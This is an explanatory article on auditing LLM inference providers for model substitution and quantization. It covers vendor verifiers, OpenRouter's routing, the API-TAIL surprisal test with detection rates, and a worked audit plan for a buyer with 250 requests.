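Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* gives results for Kimi K2 Thinking from 15 November 2025. Moonshot's standard service made 1,958 tool calls, its Turbo service 1,984 and the provider Fireworks 1,703, all in a valid format. Checking only the format would not have revealed that Fireworks made 13% fewer calls than Moonshot's standard service. These results are a year old, so they are weak evidence of how the providers perform today.

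The newer Kimi Vendor Verifier, released with Kimi K2.6, has six parts. The first checks that the provider enforces the required sampling settings, because wrong settings had caused many of the poor scores users reported. The others test image reading, harder visual questions, long mathematical answers, tool calls and programming. The long answers can expose KV-cache faults and quantization losses that short tests miss. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports scores only for Moonshot's own service, including 98.4% on a mathematics competition and 91.0% on image reading. Moonshot promises a public leaderboard of providers.

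OpenRouter passes customers' requests to many competing providers, so it can compare them on live traffic. In October 2025 it introduced Exacto, which sends requests only to providers with better tool-calling records (Chris Clark, *Provider Variance*, 2025). Exacto's provider lists were fixed and soon went out of date. OpenRouter's *Auto Exacto* describes the replacement, which applies by default to any request with tools and re-ranks providers about every five minutes using speed, tool-call success and benchmark scores. Customers can see the current speed and success rate on each model's page, according to the documentation, also titled *Auto Exacto*.

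OpenRouter reports that providers differ most just after a model's release, when engines still need fixes for its new formats. Waiting a few weeks could therefore avoid some faults. But a high rank shows only that a provider works well, since a fast 4-bit version with reliable tool calls could outrank a slower, exact one.

### A buyer with 250 requests

Suppose the customer-service company buys access to Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, and the provider returns no log-probabilities. The company can afford 250 test requests and rent a GPU to run its own copy of the model.

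It could use all 250 requests on model equality testing, with 10 answers to each of 25 prompts. That would probably detect a provider that always used another company's model, but not one that replaced a tenth of the answers. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) estimates the missing probabilities by sending the same text many times and counting the results, which also uses up requests quickly.

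*API-TAIL* (2026) needs only one answer to each prompt. The company sends 200 of its customers' real questions, then runs its own copy of the model over the answers. For each token, the copy gives a surprisal s (the negative logarithm of the token's probability), the average surprisal H it would expect at that position, and the variance σ² around that average. The score for the whole answer is

z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

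For a 100-token answer with an average surprisal of 1.9, an expected average of 1.5 and a variance of 1 per token, z is 40/10 = 4.

An honest provider may use an unusual temperature, which shifts all the scores together. The method therefore chooses the temperature at which the scores add up to about zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. For this model at the provider's default settings, more than five such answers out of 200 count as evidence of substitution. The researchers set that limit by running the real model under 19 acceptable configurations. The company should set its own limit the same way, using its own kind of questions.

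In tests with 200 requests, the chance of detecting a provider that replaced 10% of the answers depended heavily on the substitute:

| Substitute for Qwen3.8-27B | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's platform | 0% |

API-TAIL wrongly flagged each of 17 honest endpoints in at most 0.2% of audits. Model equality testing, adapted to the same 200 requests and acceptable settings, never detected 10% substitution in the short-answer tests. The comparison comes from API-TAIL's own paper, but Cai and colleagues' result with mixed answers is consistent with it.

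API-TAIL treats 4-bit weights as acceptable, and all three 4-bit Qwen endpoints passed almost every time, so the company should use its other 50 requests to check for quantization. It can do this with Token-DiFR at temperature 0, where the method needs no shared seed. It must first confirm that the provider applies the temperature setting, because six of the 36 endpoints checked for API-TAIL did not. At 400 tokens per answer, the 50 requests would give 20,000 tokens, more than the few thousand that Karvonen and colleagues usually needed in controlled tests. The company can then compare the provider's average gap with those from its own 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit copies.

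The scoring takes minutes of GPU time, so the company can repeat the whole procedure. If one audit has a 69% chance of catching a substitution, two independent audits would both miss it about 10% of the time.

### What a difference doesn't reveal

A failed test shows that the provider's answers differ from the reference, but not why. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five providers of Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 0. Groq's results were close to the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template, which probably explains much of their difference.

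An accidental bug can degrade a model's output more visibly than deliberate cost-cutting. The formatting bugs in vLLM made Kimi K2 lose most of its valid tool calls, while secretly using 8-bit weights might cause almost no visible change. Willison notes that knowing a provider's quantization isn't always enough to predict how well its model will perform.

Harmless settings can also cause alarms. API-TAIL flagged the Qwen developer's own service in 27% of short-answer audits when its acceptable settings did not include repetition penalties. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) presents a test that flagged a different model 78% of the time and a small temperature change only 8% of the time. But the test also flagged the same model at a different reasoning effort 61% of the time, so an alarm is weak evidence of substitution.

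A close match with a specific other model is the strongest text-only evidence of substitution, but Zhang and colleagues write that such a match supports a different identity without proving it or establishing the operator's intent. A routing error like Anthropic's in August 2025 could send requests to the wrong model. An attacker who replaced the weights on a provider's servers could produce the same test result as a provider that switched models to save money.

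The company can narrow down the cause of a difference before it accuses the provider. If the provider accepts plain text without applying a chat template, the company can format the prompts itself and repeat the test. If the difference disappears, the template was the cause. If it remains, the company should ask for the engine version, number format, sampling settings and any added instructions, then run its own copy with the same configuration. If the difference still persists, the company has a good reason to change providers, whatever the cause.
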